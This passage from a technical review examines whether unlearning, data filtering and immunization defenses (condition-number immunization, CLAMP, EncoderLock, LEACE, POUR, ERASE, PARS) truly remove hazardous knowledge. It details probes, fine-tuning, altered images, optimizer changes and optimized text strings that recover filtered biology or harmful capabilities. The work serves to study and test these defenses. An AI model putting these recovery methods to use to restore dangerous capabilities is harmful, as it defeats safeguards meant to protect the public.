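O'Brien and colleagues searched for a single change to the hidden states that would make a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, which is similar to training a prompt, and then tested it on other questions. The change raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but did not work when the models rated each answer separately. They suspect that it taught the models better ways to choose between options. The same rise in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

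In the second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues wrote false versions of the biology papers and trained on them, hoping that wrong beliefs would make the model even harder to retrain. Instead, the false papers often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. Successfully falsified text cannot teach correct facts, so they suspect that its biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the original meaning may also have survived the falsification. Either way, a score can rise for several reasons unrelated to stored facts.

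### Probes on Evo 2

A filtered model can also reveal more than its developer expected. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers withheld one broad category of viral data to reduce the risk of misuse. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning or linear probes could make up for the missing data.

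One test measured how well the model's scores ranked a set of laboratory measurements, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect ranking. The released model averaged 0.034. After fine-tuning on the kind of data that had been withheld, it averaged 0.164, close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter. Wei and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the released model's hidden states, without changing its weights. The probes predicted the measurements about as well as a model trained without filtering.

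The released Evo 2 is itself a model that was never trained on the withheld data, to the extent that the filter worked, so the probes' results cannot reflect a memory of that data. They must come from features learned on other sequences, combined with the labeled measurements used to fit the probes. Wei and colleagues write that the signals may already be present in the model's representations, which is a reasonable description as long as readers do not take it to mean that the excluded data left a trace.

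The comparison with ESM 2 cannot show how much the filter achieved, because ESM 2 has a different design and works on proteins rather than DNA. A closer comparison would use a second Evo 2 whose training included the withheld data. Running the same probe on a randomly initialized Evo 2 would also help test whether the probe had learned patterns specific to the sets of measurements, since its training and test examples came from the same sets.

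Wei and colleagues claim rapid recovery only in some cases. Fine-tuning transferred quickly to held-out sequences that closely resembled the training data, which they call unsurprising. It transferred much less to more distant sequences, and one test showed no significant improvement. By Deeb and Roger's standard, the closely related sequences are a poor test of surviving knowledge because a model can learn much of the answer from the training data. Even the improved ranking score is low, and predicting a measurement is a narrower task than designing something new.

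### Where filtering has and has not worked

The results for Evo 2 and the *Deep Ignorance* models support different conclusions, and Casper and colleagues offer a possible reason. The effects of filtering seem to last longer when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field than when it removes a narrow topic, which a model may be able to reconstruct from related topics. They count the Evo 2 study among the narrow cases.

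Filtering also works poorly against tendencies such as toxic language. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, these models did not consistently resist the fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A model needs precise facts to answer an expert biology question, but not to be rude or to go along with a request. The few examples used in recovery training may be enough to teach such behavior. In that case, even a never-trained model will show it, and researchers can correctly conclude from this control that nothing specific survived.

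For commercial models, outsiders often cannot make the comparison. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. But developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another did not.

Kimi K3.1 Pro raises the same problem. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, removed cyberattack material from the open-weight model's training. To measure the effect of the removal, an evaluator would need to give the same recovery training to this model and to a matched version trained with the material. The older Kimi K3 is a poor substitute for the matched version because its hacking scores were weak, possibly for a different reason. According to The Decoder, a US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's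 model Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about cyberattacks, so if the accusation is true, those outputs would contain little on the subject, and K3's training was partly filtered by accident.

### What "survives" can mean

Deeb and Roger's definition concerns information in the weights, while a user cares about how easily a capability comes back. Rosati and colleagues give an example in which the two come apart completely. A model consists of one weight, θ, which starts at 0. It trains on one harmful example, whose correct answer Y is either −1 or 1, and then on many harmless examples whose correct answer is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and ten harmless examples, the weight develops like this:

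```
start                        θ = 0
after the harmful example    θ = 0.5·Y
after 10 harmless examples   θ = 0.5¹¹·Y  ≈  0.0005·Y
```

The sign of θ still reveals Y with certainty, so by Deeb and Roger's definition all the information survives. The model's output is practically 0, but a readout that amplified it 2,000 times would recover Y at once. Relearning Y by gradient descent takes about as long as learning it from scratch, so a fine-tuning test would barely detect the surviving information.

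Conversely, the retrained image networks contain no information from the deleted images, yet a probe trained on new labeled pictures recognizes three quarters of them.

It therefore helps to say that knowledge "survives" only to the extent that a defended model outperforms a model never trained on that knowledge, with the same new component added to both. The RMU model meets this standard even without that control, because removing one direction from its hidden states was enough to restore its biology score. The circuit-broken model meets it because matched models that lacked the data could not reach its performance. The same comparison would be easy to run for the decoder results on TOFU. The original language model, before training on the invented authors, can serve as the control, and an evaluator would only have to fit the same decoders to its hidden states.

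## Defenses aimed at readouts, and the limit of perfect erasure

To stop a readout, a developer has to alter the hidden states it trains on, either by scaling them so that the readout trains slowly or by changing them so that it can't recover the answer.

### Making a linear probe train slowly

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, chose to slow the readout down. Their defense, condition-number immunization, assumes that the user freezes the model and fits a linear probe by gradient descent. Let F be a matrix with one row of features for each harmful training example. With a squared loss, the matrix H = FᵀF describes the curvature of the probe's loss, and its singular values σ are the curvatures along different directions. The condition number κ is the largest of these divided by the smallest. With w_t for the probe's weights after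 t steps and w* for the best weights, a standard result for a suitable fixed step size is

```
κ  =  σ_max(H) / σ_min(H)

‖w_t − w*‖²  ≤  (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖w_0 − w*‖²
```

If κ is 1, the probe finishes in one step. If κ is 1,000, the squared error may shrink by as little as 0.1% per step.

Take two uncorrelated features whose directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.001, and a step size of 1:

```
               curvature    share of error left after t steps
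direction 1      1          (1 − 1)^t      =  0 after one step
direction 2      0.001      (1 − 0.001)^t  =  one half after about 693 steps
```

The user can't simply use a much larger step, because training diverges along direction 1 at any step size above 2. But the delay is easy to remove. Curvature grows with the square of a feature, so multiplying the second feature by about 31.6 raises its curvature from 0.001 to 1, and both errors then disappear in one step. The user can also skip gradient descent and solve for the best weights directly, with y for the correct answers:

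```
w*  =  (Fᵀ·F)⁻¹ · Fᵀ·y
```

An ordinary computer can solve for a readout on 512 features almost instantly, so the defense only slows one way of training. A feature with values −0.03 and 0.03 separates two classes as well as one with values −1 and 1, unless the values are so small that rounding erases the difference.

To create the imbalance, Zheng and colleagues train the model on the sum of three terms:

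```
R_ill(H_harmful)  +  R_well(H_ordinary)  +  ordinary loss

R_ill(H)   =  1 / ( ½·average of σ²  −  ½·σ_min² )
R_well(H)  =  ½·σ_max²  −  ½·average of σ²
```

R_ill decreases as the smallest curvature on harmful data falls further below the rest, and R_well decreases as the curvatures on ordinary data become more equal. The two goals can conflict. If the harmful and ordinary data vary along the same directions in the same order of importance, no linear feature extractor can make one task slow to learn and the other fast.

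The defense worked well on a small linear model of house prices, where it raised κ 19-fold for the task treated as harmful and cut it to a twentieth for the permitted one. The effect was much smaller on ResNet-18, where κ rose 2.4-fold for recognizing car models and 3.3-fold for recognizing the country where someone took a photograph. By the formula above, that means roughly two to three times as many steps. Accuracy on ImageNet, the general image collection used for the original training, fell from 68.2% to 62.4% and 65.0%, respectively. The defense did better on a vision transformer, raising κ 8-fold and 21-fold and improving ImageNet accuracy by about a point.

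Even a very high κ does not guarantee slow training. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula gives only an upper bound on the remaining error. In the two-feature example, suppose the correct answer depends only on the first feature and the probe starts at zero. Its weight on the second feature is already right, and training finishes in one step even though κ is 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the speed also depends on the size of the gradients, and their method, BECON, tries to make the gradients small on harmful data as well. BECON defends against fine-tuning of a whole language model, whose best weights users cannot calculate directly.

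*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* raises another objection, that a high condition number doesn't guarantee lasting protection, and proposes trapping the user's training in a poor minimum instead. Such a trap can't stop a linear probe, because the probe's loss is convex and so has no poor minima.

### Locking the encoder

In *Probe-Me-Not*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present EncoderLock, a method meant to make a model's features useless for prohibited images, whatever head a user trains on those features. They look for weights that matter for the prohibited images but not for the permitted ones, and change only those. They then train new heads on the altered features, adjust the weights again to make these heads fail, and repeat the cycle over several rounds.

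There are three versions, for developers with different amounts of data. One needs labeled examples of the prohibited images, and another needs only unlabeled ones. The third starts with a description of the prohibited theme, which an AI agent uses to write prompts for an image generator.

Ding and colleagues report that EncoderLock gave better protection than methods based on non-transferable learning in tests with at least twelve kinds of images and three network designs. In one test, they tried to make a large vision transformer from Facebook useless for military images while keeping it useful for civilian ones.

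Repeatedly training new heads makes the defense harder to beat than training against a single head. But an attacker's new head may still succeed. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with tweets, a new classifier recovered some of the hidden information even though the encoder had defeated five adversaries at once. Ding and colleagues also assume that the user sees only the encoder's final features and doesn't know its structure or weights. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can train a head on the features of any earlier layer.

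### Shrinking the updates

Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, designed CLAMP to withstand thousands of training steps, many more than a developer can simulate. They shape the model so that each harmful update is smaller than the one before. If the first update has length 1 and each later one is at most 0.9 times as long as the last, the total distance can never exceed

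```
1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...  =  1 / (1 − 0.9)  =  10
```

The developer can therefore limit how far a user gets with unlimited training by simulating only a short stretch of it. Another penalty creates high curvature along the directions that harmful training would follow. Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstood long fine-tuning of image classifiers, image generators and language models, while the models remained useful and easy to adapt to harmless tasks.

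Updates also shrink during successful training as the weights approach their best values, so shrinking updates alone don't show that training has failed. CLAMP works only if the updates become negligible before the weights become useful. A different learning rate changes both the length of the first update and how fast later ones shrink, so the limit holds only for the kind of training the developer anticipated.

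### Slightly altered training images

Li and colleagues, who weakened two defenses for image generators by rescaling attention weights, also tested condition-number immunization and CLAMP on frozen features. They fitted linear probes to the 512 features of defended ResNet-18 networks, using four image datasets that they treated as harmful tasks. They trained the probes on images with each pixel changed by at most one or two of its 255 brightness steps, and tested them on unaltered images.

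They chose the alterations with the help of the defended network. The search looked for changes that would raise the accuracy of a simulated probe and spread the features over more directions. Li and colleagues measured the spread with the participation ratio:

```
participation ratio  =  (sum of σ)² / (sum of σ²)

σ = 1 and 0.001      →  1.002
σ = 1 and 1          →  2
```

The ratio measures how many directions the features effectively use, so raising it reverses the effect of condition-number immunization. A search like this could score well by hiding each image's label in its pixels, so Li and colleagues tested the simulated probes on unaltered images that were not used to fit them.

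The table gives protection scores, the percentage by which a probe on the defended network was less accurate than one on the undefended network after the same training. A negative score means the probe on the defended network was more accurate.

| Defense | Images | Ordinary training images | Altered training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | Stanford Cars | 21.0 | −2.3 |
| Condition number | Food-101 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
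| Condition number | Flowers-102 | 5.6 | −1.4 |
| Condition number | VMMRdb-196 (vehicles) | 35.6 | 26.6 |
| CLAMP | Stanford Cars | 38.1 | 17.0 |
| CLAMP | Food-101 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| CLAMP | Flowers-102 | 20.6 | 4.8 |

On VMMRdb-196, the altered images lowered CLAMP's score to −8.8. Random noise of the same strength was less effective on all four datasets, so the attack depends on knowing the defended network's weights.

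Substantial protection remained in two cases, condition-number immunization on VMMRdb-196 and CLAMP on Stanford Cars. The participation ratio may explain the first. Immunization had lowered it from 1.76 to 1.23 on VMMRdb-196, and the altered images raised it only to 1.48. On the other three collections, the altered images brought the ratio close to or above the undefended network's level.

Some of the accuracy gains came from altered images being easier to learn from, not from countering the defense. On Food-101, altering the images raised the accuracy of probes on the CLAMP network from 28.0% to 33.1%, but it also raised the undefended network's accuracy from 29.5% to 34.2%. On Flowers-102, only the CLAMP network gained, by nearly six points, so the alterations did counter the defense there.

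Li and colleagues removed most of the protection that had remained on VMMRdb-196 with a much simpler change. They kept the ordinary images but trained the probe with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size, and the score fell from 35.6 to 10.1. The defended network's accuracy doubled from 7.8% to 15.6%, above the 11.7% that the undefended network had reached with plain gradient descent. One would expect this if the defense had mostly slowed the probe and left the information in place. On Flowers-102, a probe on the immunized network had caught up by the fiftieth pass over the ordinary images, at 78.7% compared with 78.1% for the undefended network.

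CLAMP's score also fell when the learning rate was ten times higher, from 38.1 to 23.2 on Stanford Cars and from 20.6 to 6.9 on Flowers-102. The original rate was probably too low for a fair test. In the CLAMP tests, a probe on the undefended network recognized only 16% of the cars, compared with 28% in the condition-number tests.

These defenses were also trained on real images of the harmful task, which a real developer might not have. Li and colleagues repeated condition-number immunization with synthetic images generated from the class names. The protection score was then 6.7 on Stanford Cars, 6.5 on VMMRdb-196 and −5.0 on Flowers-102. EncoderLock's third version also relies on synthetic images, but its method is different and may work better with them.

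Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three small language models, this time against LoRA adapters. After ordinary harmful training, the defended models gave harmful answers to under 5% of harmful requests. Adding an optimized string of text to the training requests raised this to 60–82% and removed most of CLAMP's advantage over the undefended models. But the ordinary training was a weak attack. The scores imply that one of the models gave harmful answers only about 6% of the time even without the defense.

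### Erasing what a linear probe can read

A defense that removes information is harder to get around than one that shrinks it. Linear concept erasure prevents linear probes from using hidden states to make one chosen distinction, such as cat or dog. Cai and colleagues describe LEACE as a method that uses a least-squares fit to find a linear map, plus a constant shift, that gives every class the same average hidden state. Fitting the map requires labeled examples of every class.

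The gradients of a linear probe show why equal averages are enough. Let f_k be the share of examples in class k and m the average hidden state that all classes now have. Suppose a probe ignores the hidden state and gives each class its share f_k as its probability:

```
dLoss/dw_k  =  average of (p_k − t_k)·h  =  f_k·m − f_k·m  =  0
dLoss/db_k  =  average of (p_k − t_k)    =  f_k − f_k      =  0
```

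The loss is convex and all its gradients are zero, so no linear probe can reach a lower loss than this one. This holds for any learning rate or optimizer, which is a far stronger guarantee than a high condition number gives.

The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear readouts. Suppose the hidden states of cats are split evenly between −2 and 2, and those of dogs between −1 and 1. Both averages are zero, but squaring the hidden state gives 4 for every cat and 1 for every dog. A related method, QLEACE, also makes the variance of each class equal, which would rule out this example but not every other. If cats are split evenly between −1 and 1, while three quarters of dogs are at 0 and the rest are split evenly between −2 and 2, both classes have the same average and variance. But the square is 1 for every cat and either 0 or 4 for every dog.

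### Projecting a class away

POUR removes the direction that a classifier associates with one class. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, start from neural collapse, in which the head's weight vectors point toward the class means. With w_u for the head's weight vector for the unwanted class, the new features are

```
z′  =  z − w_u · (w_u·z) / ‖w_u‖²
```

In the ideal case, the class means are spread out as evenly as possible, and Le and colleagues prove that the remaining ones stay evenly spread after the projection. Three classes in a plane show the effect of removing class A:

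```
            before               after
class A    ( 0,     1  )           0
class B    ( 0.87, −0.5)           0.87
class C    (−0.87, −0.5)          −0.87
```

Classes B and C now lie in opposite directions, as far apart as two classes can be, and the original head gives all three classes equal scores on an image from class A. Le and colleagues call the method optimal in this sense. But a new head can still recognize class A. If it gives A a constant score of 0.4, B a score of h and C a score of −h, it classifies all three correctly. The same construction works for any larger number of classes, because the forgotten class is always at zero and the others are not.

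Real features are less tidy than in the ideal case, so a new head may recover less. But Gao and colleagues' probe still recognized most of the forgotten images after SVD, which also suppresses feature directions.

Le and colleagues report that POUR outperformed earlier methods on two standard image datasets and one dataset of tissue samples, and that it preserved knowledge of the remaining classes. Their main measure for features compares the similarity of two networks' hidden states, but does not test whether a new readout can find the forgotten class.

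The simplest version of POUR adds the projection after the last layer, where anyone with the weights can delete it. Another version trains the layers below to produce the projected features, using only images of the unwanted class. This is harder to undo, but it may leave usable features in earlier layers.

### Moving one class onto another

Cai and colleagues found that even retraining a network without a class leaves features that a probe can use to recognize it. Their defense, ERASE, therefore makes the features of a forgotten class look like those of the remaining classes. Shifting the average isn't enough, because a readout could notice that the moved cluster is narrower or wider than a real one. ERASE matches the shape as well, using optimal transport, which finds the way of turning one distribution into another that moves the points least. For a bell-shaped distribution on a line,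 with averages m and standard deviations s, the rule is

```
new h  =  m_target + (s_target / s_source) · (h − m_source)
```

If cats have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and dogs have an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, a cat at 2.5 moves to −2 + 2·0.5 = −1. The cats keep their relative differences, which may be useful for other tasks, but as a group they now have the dogs' average and standard deviation.

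ERASE assigns each forgotten image to a randomly chosen remaining class. If cats are the forgotten class among ten equally common ones, each remaining class receives a ninth of the cat images. The dog class then has nine real dogs for every cat, so if their features match perfectly, the best possible classifier always answers "dog". In practice the match is never perfect. Cai and colleagues prove that if a reassigned group differs from its target class by 0.1 nats on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the best classifier recognizes at most about 8% of the cats here.

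In 36 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes, new classifiers recognized almost none of the forgotten images after ERASE. The basic method uses the model's weights and a few stored averages to estimate where the remaining classes lie. A second version, ERASE-M, stores the average and spread of every class in advance. After ERASE-M, even classifiers trained only to detect whether an image belonged to any forgotten class did little better than chance. The original head loses little accuracy because the edit moves only the images that the head would have assigned to a forgotten class.

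All of this assumes a service that keeps its weights private and sends out only the edited features. A user with the weights could run the network without the edit, so ERASE in this form can't protect an open-weight model.

### Training a language model against its own decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose decoders found removed facts in the hidden states of unlearned language models, also proposed a repair. Their method, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), adds an adversarial term to ordinary unlearning. Decoders at several layers learn to extract the unwanted answers, while the model learns to make them fail:

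```
minimize over the model:
    ordinary unlearning loss
    + weight · (the most that decoders at the chosen layers can extract)
```

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that PARS achieves perfect forgetting by their main measure on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, with comparable general ability. PARS also cut the score for the most revealing of 64 sampled answers by 82.7%. In a test question about Elton John's stag party, a decoder had produced the correct year from three other unlearned models. With PARS, neither the decoder nor the model's own output gave the year.

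PARS's gains were smaller after the models were retrained on some of the removed news text. Compared with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, PARS reduced the score for reproducing articles by 61% but the score for short facts by only 19%. As with all adversarial training, success against the decoders used in training is little evidence of success against a nonlinear readout or one at another layer. Freezing the model's weights and then training several kinds of new readouts would be a better test.

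### What zero information means

All these defenses leave some readout untested. A developer might hope to settle the matter by proving that the features contain no information about the answers at all. The standard measure is the mutual information between the labels Y and the released features Z:

```
I(Y; Z)  =  H(Y)  −  (lowest average loss that any readout of Z can reach)
```

H(Y), the entropy of the labels, is the loss from predicting each label with a probability equal to its frequency. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the features determine the label, the lowest possible loss is 0 and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If the mutual information is zero, no readout can get a loss below 0.69. With unequal labels, a readout can still get high accuracy by always choosing the most common label, but that doesn't require the features.

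"Any readout" includes nonlinear ones of every size, so zero information is a much stronger condition than LEACE's. The cats at −2 and 2 and the dogs at −1 and 1 have the same average, which satisfies LEACE's condition, but the mutual information is still the full 0.69 nats.

Perfect erasure requires that the hidden state contain no information about the answer, which a useful language model could hardly achieve for factual questions. If the hidden state identifies the building in a question, a large enough readout can use a lookup table to supply the year, even if the model never knew it. The hidden state then counts as containing all the information about the year. To remove that information completely, the model would have to stop distinguishing questions that have different answers. Researchers therefore usually measure what a limited kind of readout can extract, which is easier to interpret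 but doesn't cover every readout.

### Recovery in one step from zero information

Rosati and colleagues prove that even I(Y; Z) = 0 would not guarantee slow recovery by fine-tuning. Their counterexample is the earlier network with output abX and correct answer X, but with b fixed at 1. If a = 0 at release, the feature aX is 0 for every input, so I(Y; Z) = 0, yet a single training step makes every answer correct. The model could also have reached a = 0 without ever seeing harmful data. Rosati and colleagues add a second weight for a harmless task and train only that weight, so a stays at its starting value of zero.

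Something similar holds for larger models whose last step computes Wφ + b from earlier features φ. Setting W to zero makes the output the same for every input. But changing W still affects the output exactly as it did before the erasure, because the effect depends on φ and not on W's current value. The speed of training depends on this effect, which mutual information doesn't measure because it describes only what the output currently reveals.

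Rosati and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the harmless task of sorting news stories into four topics. They froze the model and trained a small head on its last hidden state h, then set one of the head's matrices, A, to zero. For every story, the output of that part of the head was

```
z  =  A · (s·B·h)  =  0
```

B is another matrix from the trained head, and s is a scale they varied between runs. They then retrained only A. The table gives the typical number of steps to 70% accuracy on validation examples, and the accuracy on test examples after 500 steps.

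| Scale s | Steps to 70% | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85.3 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 84.3 |
| 0.0625 | 31 | 80.1 |
| 0.02 | 306 | 83.1 |
| 0.01 | more than 500 | 31.4 |
| 0 | more than 500 | 26.5 |

All six models had the same uninformative z at release, but some recovered in one step and others not at all. The failure at s = 0.01 isn't real protection either, because training at scale s is equivalent to training at scale 1 with the learning rate multiplied by s². Raising the learning rate 10,000-fold would therefore offset the scaling. At s = 0, A receives no gradient, but a user could train a different part of the head.

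The model could recover quickly even though z contained no information, because h had not changed and still supported the task. A user could have ignored the erased layer and attached a readout to h. The experiment gives less evidence about how quickly a model learns a task from general features alone, because only A was erased, and B and the final classifier after A had already been trained on the same four topics. Replacing both with new random matrices would show how much that earlier training contributed.

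The BERT-Tiny experiment gave a similar result with a less complete erasure. Linear readouts extracted an estimated 0.457 nats about the removed news categories before scrubbing and 0.115 afterwards, slightly less than the 0.140 from a random network. The scrubbed model still relearned the categories much faster than the random network learned them.

### What erasure can still do

Unlearning and data filtering could still slow recovery by raising the starting loss, changing which features the model can reach, or making its weights respond less to harmful training. Rosati and colleagues rule out only a guarantee that rests on mutual information alone. Such a guarantee would need a minimum number of training steps that holds for every model with zero mutual information, and one of those models can recover the capability in a single step. A stronger guarantee needs assumptions about the attack,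 such as limits on the step size and on which weights the user can train.

Removing all information about the labels from the features is a conclusive defense when the user can't train the model at all. If a service releases only its final features and those contain nothing about the labels, no readout of them will work, however much data and computing power the user has. ERASE is designed for this situation. With open weights, however, the user can also read earlier layers and train the erased ones.

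The counterexample is also an unusually easy task to relearn, because the answer is identical to the input and a single weight can pass it on. A model that has lost a thousand unrelated dates can't regain them that way, even if its gradients are excellent. Each training example supplies only one date, so the user needs a training example for every date.
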